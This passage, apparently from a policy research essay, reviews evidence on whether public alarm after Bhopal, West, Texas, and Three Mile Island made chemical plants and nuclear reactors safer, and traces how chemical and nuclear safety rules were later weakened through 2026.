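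- A new Chemical Safety Board would investigate accidents and recommend changes, much as the National Transportation Safety Board does for air crashes. It could not fine anyone, and it did not open until 1998 because for years it had no funding.

Fifteen years passed between Bhopal and the deadline for American plants to comply with the EPA's rule. Congress would have amended the Clean Air Act even without the accidents, since no disaster prompted other parts of the 1990 law, such as the acid rain programme. The accidents more plausibly explain why Congress included these three provisions.

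Alarm can be slow to change practice, even for the chemical that caused it. The plant at Institute went on storing methyl isocyanate for a quarter of a century after Bhopal. In 2008 an explosion at the site, by then owned by the German company Bayer, killed two workers and threw debris towards a tank of the chemical. The Chemical Safety Board investigated, Congress held a hearing and residents organised. Bayer cut its stocks of the chemical by about 80 per cent and stopped making it in 2011. Residents were suing to stop production by then, but Bayer had already agreed to phase out the pesticide it was used for, so the company had little business reason to continue.

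### What followed in India

India's parliament also enacted a general environmental law in 1986, the same year as the US act, and in 1987 added a chapter on hazardous processes to its factory law. Rules issued in 1989, much like the Seveso Directive, required companies to identify major hazards, write safety reports and inform people nearby. A 1991 law made hazardous businesses carry insurance for victims.

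Much of the public anger was about compensation and punishment, and the results on both were poor. The government took over the victims' claims and settled with Union Carbide for $470 million in 1989. In 2010, 25 years after the leak, a court convicted seven Indian managers of negligence and sentenced them to two years.

India's laws have not prevented serious accidents. In May 2020 a tank at a plastics plant in Visakhapatnam leaked styrene vapour into nearby homes at night and killed about a dozen people. The plant had operated for years without the required environmental clearance. One accident does not establish a trend, and India has no reliable count of chemical accidents going back to 1984. But India had suffered far more from chemical accidents than Europe or the United States and had adopted similar rules, so the problem was probably weak enforcement. State inspectorates had too few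 staff for the number of factories, and public alarm over one plant did little to change that elsewhere.

### Making plants publish their emissions

The 1986 act created the Toxics Release Inventory. Manufacturers with at least ten full-time workers that handle more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical must report each year how much of it they released into air, water and land or sent away as waste. The EPA publishes the reports, but the inventory does not require any plant to pollute less. The original list had about 320 chemicals, and the EPA nearly doubled it in 1994.

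Executives expected the inventory to frighten people. Wolf quotes a corporate lawyer who predicted that the law would be "a rabble rouser", and a manager at Johnson Wax feared that public reaction would lead to more regulation. If they were right, the inventory would alarm the public a little every year, long after news coverage of Bhopal had ended.

Reported releases then fell by more than 45 per cent between 1988 and 1994. This fall is the usual evidence that the inventory worked, but it has serious gaps. Nobody tracked toxic emissions before 1987, so they may already have been falling. About a third of the companies required to report in the first year did not, and the share stayed near 30 per cent after that. Companies did not have to measure their releases, and mostly estimated them. The inventory was also designed for routine pollution. A plant could halve its daily emissions and be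 just as likely to explode, so even a real fall in releases would not mean fewer accidents like Bhopal.

Economists testing whether publicity caused the decline began with investors. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) examined how share prices changed when the EPA first released the figures in June 1989. He compared each company's return that day with the return expected from the overall market's movement. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in value. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies with higher emissions.

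Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most on the day the emissions data were released later cut their emissions by more than others in their industry. Bad publicity may have made managers act. The cuts could also reflect regression to the mean, if some companies had unusually high emissions in the first year or had overestimated them.

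The share-price result may be a mistake. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, pointed out that every company's figures came out on the same day. The usual statistical test treats each company's loss as separate evidence, but if oil shares in general fell that day, dozens of those losses would have the same cause. When she corrected for this among oil companies, the losses were no longer statistically significant. She and a colleague had earlier found that house prices in Massachusetts did not respond to the figures either.

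Bui also found that refineries had become much cleaner since 1987, and not by switching to unlisted chemicals. Their toxic emissions closely tracked their emissions of ordinary air pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, which the law had long limited, and fell when refineries spent more on controlling those pollutants. Much of the decline was therefore a by-product of conventional regulation. Refineries were also cleaner in states that had set their own targets for cutting toxic emissions, and Bui concluded that disclosure most likely worked by giving state and local governments figures to act on.

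Cohen (2001), in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, was still confident that the inventory had made companies cleaner, but conceded that nobody fully understood how. Investors who see bad news may simply expect fines and clean-up costs, without caring about a company's reputation. He cites a study in which emissions fell further in states where more people belonged to environmental organisations, which looks like an effect of public concern. But such states may also have stricter regulators, which would be an explanation close to Bui's. Bui studied only one industry, which was already heavily regulated, so publicity could have mattered more in others.

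The Toxics Release Inventory is still in place. The EPA let more companies use a shorter, less detailed form in 2006, but Congress restored the fuller reports in 2009.

### The industry's own code

In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade group, adopted Responsible Care, a programme of self-regulation, meaning safety standards that an industry sets and enforces on its own members. The motive was clearly the industry's worsening public image. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990, while the unfavourable share rose from 40 to 58 per cent. Jennifer Nash compared trade associations across industries and found that only those the public distrusted had written such environmental codes.

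Most people, except those living within a few miles of a plant, did not distinguish one chemical company from another. A careful company could therefore lose its reputation because of a careless one, and could not restore it alone. Large companies had a reason to improve the whole industry, but others could free-ride on their efforts, as Mancur Olson would have predicted.

Members had to accept ten principles and six codes with more than a hundred management practices, covering subjects such as process safety, pollution and relations with neighbours. The codes specified practices rather than results, so a company had to work towards less waste, for example, but chose its own target. Each company graded itself every year, its chief executive signed the report, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When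 King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

King and Lenox tested the programme on 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They took emissions from the Toxics Release Inventory, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size in the same industry. Members started out dirtier than comparable companies and afterwards improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, so the safer conclusion is that members improved no faster than non-members, rather than that the programme held them back.

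Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in those years, and the decline sped up after 1990 among companies that had not joined. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted critics' attention to non-members. Alternatively, members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used more years of data and found a worse result. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join the programme. Plants owned by members emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members.

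The same two economists then examined accidents, using OSHA's records of those that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69 per cent. This is the best evidence that a response to public alarm made chemical plants safer.

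Plants in the programme had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12, but they tended to be more dangerous to begin with. To estimate how many accidents they would have had without the programme, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran needed a factor that made companies more likely to join but did not otherwise affect accidents. They chose the share of a company's emissions that consisted of certain hazardous air pollutants. Companies with a large share had to cut those pollutants by law anyway, so they could join for the good publicity and follow the programme's pollution code at little extra cost. The method fails if that share also affects accidents directly. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that it doesn't, because equipment that burns off fumes does not stop a vessel from bursting. A sceptic could reply that plants with different emissions also handle different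 chemicals, some of which catch fire more easily.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The study contains only 304 accidents, and the main result is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a lenient standard. There was no clear effect on fatal accidents. The estimates are also hard to reconcile. The estimated reduction from membership was 5.75 per 100 plants for accidents caused by process failures or breaches of related safety standards, but only 2.99 for accidents of all kinds, which include the first group. When the economists instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was 0.66 per 100 plants, or roughly 30 per cent of the accidents that members would otherwise have had. This smaller figure is more plausible, although matching can't correct for differences between companies that the data leave out.

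Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, use companies' costs and benefits to explain why the programme reduced accidents but not pollution. An accident destroys equipment and brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Managers can prevent some accidents cheaply by paying attention, and workers will cooperate because their own lives are at risk. Cutting pollution usually means buying equipment or redesigning a process, and companies gained little from it because many of the chemicals in the inventory had no legal limit. Under this explanation, the code reduced accidents by reminding executives of their own interests, but it did not get them to spend money for other people's benefit.

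This makes it hard to tell how much credit public alarm deserves. Companies had a financial reason to avoid accidents, but they had the same reason before 1989. If the study is right, executives acted on that reason because they feared for the industry's reputation.

Investors seem to have believed in the programme. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did more damage to the others after a major crisis in the industry, and that this damage shrank once the industry had its self-regulatory body. The accident record may justify investors' confidence, but the pollution record does not.

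The programme made independent audits compulsory for all members in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King has since argued in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes need impartial checks and pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. The threat of government regulation backed the US nuclear industry's self-regulating body from the start.

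### Counting accidents under the rules

The EPA counted 1,517 accidents with serious consequences at plants in its Risk Management Program between 2004 and 2013, or about 150 a year. Between 2016 and 2020 the average was about 100 a year, a third lower. Some of the decline was because the number of plants in the program also fell, to about 12,000.

Plants report these accidents themselves, usually in updates filed every five years, so a plant that closes or leaves the programme may never report its last ones. The programme counts only accidents involving the 140 chemicals it covers. Casualty figures are even less useful for judging a trend. About 17,000 people were hurt or sought medical treatment in the ten years to 2013, but some 15,000 of those cases followed a single refinery fire in Richmond, California, in 2012.

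The decline is also hard to attribute to the rule, because the rule had been in force for five years when the first of these periods began and there is no comparable group of plants that it didn't cover. Automation, newer equipment, OSHA's standard and Responsible Care could all have contributed.

The European figures have similar problems. About 12,000 sites now fall under the Seveso Directive, and governments report around 30 major accidents a year, with no steep trend. The European Community had ten members when reporting began and the European Union now has 27, so a flat count could mean that each plant has become safer. But governments have also become better at reporting, and the definition of a major accident has changed. The reported accident rate per plant is about a third of the American rate, but the two are not comparable because the European count leaves out many smaller accidents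 that the EPA includes.

These counts don't show whether the laws won after Seveso and Bhopal worked well or hardly at all.

### West, Texas, 2013

A fire broke out at a fertiliser store in the town of West, Texas, on the evening of 17 April 2013. About twenty minutes later, some 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. The blast killed fifteen people, most of them volunteer firefighters and others who had come to help, and injured more than 260. It also wrecked a nursing home, a block of flats and a school.

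The store had reported its ammonium nitrate to the state of Texas, as the 1986 act required, but the disclosure led to no precautions. The firefighters did not know how to deal with the chemical. OSHA had last inspected the site in 1985, and neither its process-safety standard nor the EPA's accident rule covered ammonium nitrate.

The explosion came two days after the Boston Marathon bombing, when much of the national press was following the hunt for the bombers. That August, President Obama ordered federal agencies to review chemical safety. The EPA finished its new accident rule more than three years later, a week before he left office.

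| Date | What happened to the EPA's accident rule |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | The EPA issues a stricter rule. After an accident, plants must look for its root cause and hire outside auditors, and some industries must consider safer technology. |
| June 2017 | Under President Trump, the EPA delays the rule until 2019. A court overturns the delay in August 2018. |
| December 2019 | The EPA repeals most of the rule. |
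| March 2024 | Under President Biden, the EPA restores much of it and adds new requirements. |
| March 2025 | Under President Trump again, the EPA announces that it will reconsider the 2024 rule. |
| February 2026 | The EPA proposes to weaken or remove many of its requirements. |

EPA's latest proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), would change the provisions on safer technology, among others. *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), an August summary by the law firm Spencer Fane, describes the proposal as an effort to reduce burdens on industry and bring the rule closer to OSHA's standard. The firm wrote that the comment period had closed and that it expected a final rule later that year.

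Plants have until May 2027 to meet the main requirements of the 2024 rule. The 2017 rule had a similar grace period, and the EPA repealed that rule before the deadline for outside audits and safer technology. If the new proposal becomes final before May 2027, the main reforms that followed West will have been law twice without any plant having to comply with them. No version of the rule added ammonium nitrate to the list of chemicals it covers.

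Fading attention only partly explains the reversals. Each followed a change of president, and opponents of the rule argued that it was expensive, that accidents were already declining and that federal investigators had concluded in 2016 that somebody started the fire at West deliberately (others dispute this, and it would not explain why the fertiliser was stored so dangerously). But an administration takes little political risk in repealing a rule that few voters have heard of. The 1986 act and the 1990 amendments are statutes, and they have survived every president since. After West, Congress passed no comparable law, so reform depended on a regulation that the next administration could begin to undo.

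The Chemical Safety Board, which Congress did write into the 1990 law, has fared better against similar opposition. The Trump administration argued that the board duplicated work by the EPA and OSHA, according to Chemistry World's *Congress rescues industry watchdog earmarked for closure by Trump administration*, and proposed closing it in five budgets. Congress refused each time. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* reports that in January 2026 Congress gave the board $14 million to fund it through September, in a package that passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15.

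The public seems to have had little to do with that rescue. The board's defenders included the industry it investigates. The Chlorine Institute, a trade group, told The Spokesman-Review in 2025 that it was "deeply concerned" by the plan to close the board. Companies can learn from the board's reports on other firms' accidents, and the board cannot penalise them.

The White House made its sixth proposal to close the board in its budget for the year beginning in October 2026. In May 2026 the board was investigating a deadly chemical disaster at a mill in Longview, Washington. OPB (2026) reported that Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, who represents the area in Congress and sits on the committee that decides the board's funding, told constituents about the proposed cut in a video and called the board "an important partner" in getting a thorough investigation.

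## Nuclear power: protest before Three Mile Island and reform after it

Most of the alarm over aircraft and chemical plants came after accidents, which makes it hard to separate the effects of fear from the effects of what investigators learned. But many Americans turned against nuclear power years before any accident at a power plant had frightened the country. If that early opposition made reactors safer, the improvement didn't depend on lessons from such an accident.

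### Opposition without an accident

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted the new industry and regulated its safety, the same conflict of duties that critics later complained of at the FAA. At first the opponents were mostly people who lived near a proposed plant. They succeeded at Bodega Bay in northern California and at Ravenswood in New York City, where utilities cancelled their plans after AEC staff indicated approval was unlikely. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) describes how new networks of activists grew out of these local fights.

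A company needed a construction permit before it could build a reactor and an operating licence before it could run one. Opponents could file objections in both licensing proceedings, and from about 1968 they usually did. In 1971 a group fighting the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a court case against the AEC under a new environmental law. The ruling required the AEC to write its own assessment of each plant's environmental effects, instead of relying on the company's, and to consider more than radiation. Licensing stopped for 18 months while the agency worked out how to comply.

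The AEC chose not to appeal. That August, President Nixon appointed the economist James Schlesinger as its new chairman. Schlesinger soon told industry leaders not to expect the agency to fight their "political, social and commercial battles". The opponents had changed how the AEC licensed every reactor, but the Calvert Cliffs reactors they had objected to eventually received their licences.

In January 1972 the AEC opened hearings on emergency core cooling, the system that floods a reactor with water if the normal supply fails. Small-scale tests in Idaho had recently gone badly, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, publicly argued that the system might not work. The hearings lasted a year and a half and produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony. Three states and an alliance of sixty campaign groups took part, along with the utilities and the four main reactor manufacturers.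 Activists accused the AEC of silencing its own engineers' doubts, and the national press covered the dispute. The AEC then adopted new cooling standards and applied them to reactors already running, which it rarely did with major requirements.

According to Benson, the AEC opened the hearings in response to public criticism. The Idaho tests might eventually have led it to tighten its standards anyway, even if nobody outside the agency had heard of the tests.

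The hearings badly damaged the AEC's credibility and contributed to Congress's decision to abolish it. In 1975 a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over safety, while another took over research and promotion. Blandford and May (2012), in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, attribute the split mainly to politics and the need for public confidence. Congress also wanted to reorganise energy research after the 1973 oil crisis. In 1977 Congress abolished its own Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, long an ally of the industry, after several veteran members had retired or lost their seats.

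The political version of fatalism fits this history poorly. By the end of 1977, before the accident at Three Mile Island, opponents of nuclear power had helped bring about a new regulator, stricter cooling standards and much longer licensing reviews.

### What the opposition did for safety

Most of the opponents' formal objections failed. The economist Linda Cohen examined construction-permit hearings in a 1979 study that Benson summarises. Officials rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections, such as those about a plant's safety or environmental effects, and upheld only four that she classed as major. Objections about procedure failed less often, in 21 of 40 cases. Terry Lodge, an anti-nuclear lawyer in Ohio, thought the industry had collapsed under its own weight and that activists had been "gnats flying around the giant's head".

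But a failed objection could still have an effect. Hearings in which opponents questioned a plant's ability to prevent or contain an accident took about 11 months longer than others that began in the same year. Procedural objections made no clear difference to the length of hearings. Cohen concluded that opponents seldom managed to delay a plant through legal manoeuvres, and that the delays arose mainly because the regulator's staff were unsure about safety. She warned that attempts to speed up licensing might make reactors less safe.

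When Cohen wrote, researchers had little data to test that warning. Benson tested it with the reports that plants must file after events such as an unplanned shutdown, the failure of a safety system or a release of radioactivity above the legal limit. The NRC standardised these reports in 1984, and he counted them month by month for 115 reactors until 2020. He compared reactors of similar age at the same point in time, allowing for their size, their builders' experience and the politics of their state.

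Reactors that had gone through longer operating-licence reviews reported fewer incidents, with about 0.4 per cent fewer reports for each extra 1 per cent of review time. These reviews averaged 21 months for licences granted before the Calvert Cliffs ruling and 82 months for applications filed after it. Benson estimates that an increase of that size corresponds to 42 per cent fewer incidents. The length of the earlier construction-permit review made no difference. He suggests that this is because companies often began building before they had finished the design, so regulators could examine the details only later.

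Opposition from state governments may have lengthened the reviews. When a state filed one standard deviation more documents than average, the review for the operating licence took about 9 per cent longer. Combining the two results suggests that this much intervention would cut incidents by between 3 and 4 per cent. Benson found no direct link between state intervention and later incidents, but his test could easily have missed an effect that small. He still doubts that the states contributed much, because their main complaint was often that people living near a plant could not evacuate in time, which has little to do with how well the plant runs.

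Benson warns that his data and methods cannot establish cause. Review time is an imperfect measure of scrutiny, since utilities also slowed projects when money was tight or demand for electricity looked weak. Few of the incidents were serious. A comparison between reactors also cannot show the benefit of a rule that applied to all of them, such as the cooling standards of the early 1970s. Those standards may have been the opponents' most valuable achievement.

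Incident counts also depend on how willing plants are to report. In *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, Bizet, Bonev and Leveque found that local monitoring and public information made French plants better at reporting their own lapses but had little or no direct effect on safety. If American plants responded to scrutiny the same way, those that opponents watched most closely would have filed more reports without being more dangerous, and Benson's figures would understate what the opposition achieved.

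He did find that reactors in more liberal states filed fewer reports, by 7 or 8 per cent for a typical difference in liberalism between states. This is surprising because states have no formal authority over reactor safety, though they can still monitor it. California, for instance, has had an independent committee since the late 1980s that inspects the Diablo Canyon plant and holds public meetings about it, but cannot give its owner orders.

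### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open in the second of two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments, concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted. Some radioactivity escaped, but the accident caused no deaths or injuries, according to the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*. About 140,000 people left the area within days, and that September about 200,000 people rallied against nuclear power in New York.

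In 1977, the same kind of valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators noticed in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer saw how dangerous the operators' confusion could have been, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. Blandford and May point out that earlier incidents foreshadowed all three major nuclear accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

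The NRC stopped issuing licences until February 1980 and drew up an action plan that focused on operators' mistakes and required better training and redesigned control rooms. The agency also inspected plants more often, stationed inspectors permanently at every plant, demanded more detailed reports and expanded emergency planning. Later it became willing to close plants for years at a time. In 1987, for example, it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

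The utilities set up a self-regulating body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). By the end of 1980 every US utility that ran or was building a reactor had joined. INPO inspects plants, accredits training programmes, circulates news of problems and helps members fix them. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) reports that it had more than 400 employees and a budget of $44 million by 1985. INPO keeps each plant's rating private, which may help managers to be frank.

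Training changed most visibly. Between 1979 and 1989, the industry's training staff grew eightfold. Utilities had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988. The number of operating reactors rose by only two-thirds in the decade after the accident, so most of the increase was in training resources per reactor.

Utilities had good reasons to make some of these reforms even if the public had stayed calm. The accident cost more than $4 billion in clean-up, liability and litigation, according to Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*. Few owners could expect an accident that bad at their own plant, but they could all expect another accident anywhere to turn the public and the NRC against every reactor in the country. The chemical industry wrote its code for a similar reason, but its trade association could not rely on a regulator to shut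 down a careless member.

### Fewer emergency shutdowns

David and colleagues studied unplanned outages as a precursor of serious accidents. These outages usually begin with a scram, in which control rods drop rapidly into the reactor core and stop the nuclear reaction, normally because an automatic system has detected a fault. A scram is the correct response to a fault, but at high power it puts equipment under sudden thermal and mechanical stress, which can cause further failures. Each scram is also another chance for the safety system itself to fail, and operators who see one every few weeks may stop treating them as emergencies.

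The hazard rate is the chance that a reactor that has run without interruption until now will stop unexpectedly in the next short interval. Suppose 200 reactors have been running for ten days. If two of them have an unplanned outage on the eleventh day, the hazard rate for that day is 1 per cent.

This is more informative than outages per year. A reactor that spends half the year shut for repairs will have few outages, simply because it is seldom running. The risk also varies during a run: it is high just after a restart, falls quickly, stays level for a while and rises again when a run has lasted a long time. David and colleagues therefore assumed that all reactors share a risk curve of the same shape, and estimated how far to scale it up or down for each plant in each period:

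Hazard on day *t* = shared curve on day *t* × factor for the plant and period × adjustment for recent maintenance

The adjustment accounts for the time since the plant last refuelled, the length of its last outage, and the early problems of a plant's first year. If a plant's factor halves, the plant is half as likely to stop unexpectedly on any given day of a run.

The study covers the 47 larger US plants that were operating by the start of 1976. Between then and the end of 1991, they had 5,349 operating spells, meaning runs from one shutdown to the next.

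| | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating spells | 1,967 | 2,081 | 1,301 |
| Average length before any shutdown, planned or not | 26 days | 33 days | 53 days |
| Average risk of an unplanned outage, relative to 1976–79 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | – | 0.73 to 0.87 | 0.46 to 0.56 |

The risk of an unplanned outage fell by a fifth in the first six years after the accident and eventually by about half. The intervals are narrow, so chance is very unlikely to explain the decline.

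The worst plants improved most. Of the 15 plants with the highest risk before the accident, 12 had a statistically significant fall, compared with 3 of the 15 with the lowest risk. The risk at Palisades in Michigan fell from 2.13 times the original average to 0.89 times. No plant became significantly worse. But in the last period, the riskiest plant was still more than eight times as likely to have an unplanned outage as the safest.

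David and colleagues give two reasons to credit the reforms. First, plants normally improve quickly when new and slowly after about ten years, but these plants improved faster after 1985, when most were about ten years old or more. That timing fits reforms that took years to complete. Second, the largest gains were at the worst plants, where regulators and INPO would have concentrated their efforts.

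Regression to the mean could explain some of the second pattern. David and colleagues reject this because the best plants did not get worse. But if the whole industry was improving, the best plants could have lost their earlier good luck without getting worse. Luck can't explain why the average risk halved, though.

The study lacks an unaffected group, which is its main weakness. The accident changed the rules for every US reactor at once, and regulators abroad studied it too. The study also doesn't show whether the risk was already falling before 1979, because it treats the four earlier years as a single period. The ferries in the invented example would have looked just as good after their safety law. Better equipment and ordinary experience would also have reduced outages. Even if the reforms caused the whole decline, the study couldn't separate the effect of the public's fear from that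 of the accident's technical lessons.

Unplanned outages also don't reflect every danger. Before the accident, the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island had the lowest risk of all 47 plants by this measure, even though it had the same valve flaw as its neighbour.

### Other signs of improvement, and the cost

Rust and Rothwell cite figures showing that automatic scrams fell from 7.4 per plant in 1980 to 1.6 in 1990. But they also found that forced outages, though rarer, lasted so much longer that reactors spent a larger share of their time in them. The NRC may have made owners fix problems properly before restarting, or the remaining breakdowns may have been worse.

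Rust and Rothwell estimate that the new conditions after Three Mile Island eliminated more than 90 per cent of the profit that owners could expect from continuing to run an existing reactor. They attribute only part of this loss to safety rules. State regulators had generally let utilities pass their costs on to customers, but they began to refuse more often after 1979, which gave owners a new reason to run their plants well. Public opposition to nuclear power reinforced both changes.

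Some critics thought the rules could be dangerous. Nichols and Wildavsky argued in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that each new safety device interacts with the rest of the plant and can create new hazards. This is a real problem in complicated machines, but the record since then suggests it did not outweigh the benefits. The NRC counted more than 500 scrams in 1985 and about 50 in 2007, with a similar number of reactors. Events with serious safety implications fell from almost 2.5 per plant to 0.1 over the same years.

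Researchers have tested the effect of at least one NRC requirement more rigorously. In 1988 the agency told every operator to carry out a probabilistic risk assessment, listing the ways an accident could unfold and estimating how likely each one is. Operators finished at different times, so researchers could compare reactors before and after. *Managing Safety‐Related Disruptions*, which covers 101 reactors from 1985 to 1998, found that safety-related disruptions fell by between 8 and 27 per cent a month after a plant submitted its assessment. Problems that had happened before were 42 per cent less likely to recur. However, operators that had finished an assessment before the NRC asked for one also kept improving in the early 1990s. They may have benefited from going over it again, but something else may also have been making all the plants safer.

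### Reactors run for profit

The steepest drop in incident reports in Benson's data came around the end of the 1990s, about 20 years after Three Mile Island, so fear of another such accident seems an unlikely cause. In those years many states stopped setting electricity prices, and utilities sold about half the country's reactors to companies that sold power on the open market. Some policymakers expected the new owners to neglect safety to save money.

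Safety seems to have improved at the reactors that were sold. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared them with reactors that stayed with regulated utilities, using difference-in-differences. The sold reactors went on to have fewer unplanned shutdowns, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced considerably more electricity. Her explanation is that a reactor is cheap to run once built, so its owner loses a lot of money every day it is shut. Regulated utilities had less to lose because they could often recover their costs from customers.

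Researchers dispute the size of the effect. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems in the data and method. The benefit became much smaller, and it was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Benson's separate count found about 17 per cent fewer incident reports at reactors that had been sold, though he doesn't claim the sales caused the difference. At the least, there is little sign that profit-seeking owners made reactors less safe.

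This partly supports the rival explanation that firms prevent accidents to protect their profits, whatever the public feels. But in a summary of her work, Hausman (2014) argued that the profit motive works only alongside a strong regulator that can shut an unsafe plant, and that her result might not hold if safety rules became weaker. The law also limits what owners must pay after a catastrophe, so their own losses give them too little reason to prevent one. The NRC had begun its long shutdowns only after Three Mile Island, so the new owners' incentive to run their reactors safely came partly from the alarm of 1979.

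### After Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Blandford and May say that people had foreseen such a flood and disregarded it. In 1999 a storm had flooded the Le Blayais plant in France without releasing radioactivity, but operators elsewhere had not learned from it. Blandford and May found that after an accident, operators tended to adopt improvements that also made their plants run more efficiently, such as standard procedures, and were less likely to spend money on protection against an uncertain disaster, such as better flood defences.

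After Fukushima many countries did spend that money:

- **United States:** In March 2012 the NRC ordered plants to prepare to cool their reactors through a long loss of power. Companies bought portable pumps and generators and set up two national depots to send more. Reactors of similar design to those at Fukushima also had to have stronger vents.
- **Europe:** Governments tested every plant against extreme floods, earthquakes and power cuts. France added protected back-up generators and created a rapid-response force. Germany decided to close its reactors instead, and burning more coal in their place cost lives.
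- **Japan:** The ministry that promoted nuclear power had also overseen its safety. A year after the accident the parties were still arguing about a new regulator, but they created an independent one in September 2012. It issued much tougher standards in 2013, and no reactor restarted under them until August 2015.

The US response weakened over time. NRC staff drafted a permanent rule that would have required plants to protect themselves against the larger floods and earthquakes that new studies had found possible. In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to drop that requirement, leaving the NRC to deal with such risks plant by plant.

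Nobody yet knows how much safer these measures have made reactors. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) estimates a 50 per cent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, given 388 reactors. At that rate, the chance of no such accident in the fifteen years since Fukushima would have been roughly 84 to 93 per cent even without these measures. The same analysis indicates that nuclear accidents worldwide have become less frequent but more severe. If so, falling counts of scrams and minor incidents could be a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe.

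Blandford and May think that public fear of radioactivity, and the well-informed groups that acted on it, pushed the nuclear industry in the United States and some other countries to learn from experience. They add that rigid ideological opposition hindered this learning by making companies and regulators less open and cooperative.

### Loosening the rules, 2025 and 2026

By 2025 about six in ten Americans favoured nuclear power, and data centres were pushing up demand for electricity. Congress had passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024, with support from both parties, to make the NRC more efficient. President Trump went much further on 23 May 2025, when he signed an executive order directing the NRC to license reactors faster and reconsider its radiation limits. He hopes to quadruple the country's nuclear output.

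The NRC began by reducing inspections. During 2025 it quietly told inspectors to check the minimum number of items each procedure allowed, rather than aim for more as before, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). In 2026 it approved wider changes that it estimates will cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent. The deepest cut proposed in an internal document seen by CNN was 56 per cent, for inspections of emergency preparedness, which the agency had expanded after Three Mile Island.

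In April 2026 the commissioners also approved plans to cut the effort devoted to security inspections by about half. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objects that the decision phases out the NRC-led mock terrorist attacks that Congress required after September 2001.

The NRC argues that some inspections took a lot of time and found very little, and that plants now perform well enough to need fewer of them. It is keeping two resident inspectors at each plant. Some of those inspections probably did waste time. But plants may perform well partly because they are inspected, in which case a good record is a weak argument for inspecting them less. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2024) found that US plants farther from the NRC's regional offices had more safety incidents and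 gave their staff less emergency training. Every plant had resident inspectors, but the distant plants tended to get less experienced ones. This suggests that the quality of oversight still matters, even in an industry with a good record.

In the summer of 2026 the NRC proposed to abandon its 50-year-old principle that plants must keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" even when it is already below the legal limit. The limits would stay the same. McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power* that NRC chairman Ho Nieh expects little change at existing plants. Pappas (2026) warns in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses. Between 1985 and 2007, workers' total exposure fell by more than 80 per cent at plants already well below the limits, so the limits alone can't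 have caused the fall. By late August the NRC was preparing to go ahead, according to Brumfiel (2026) in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule*.

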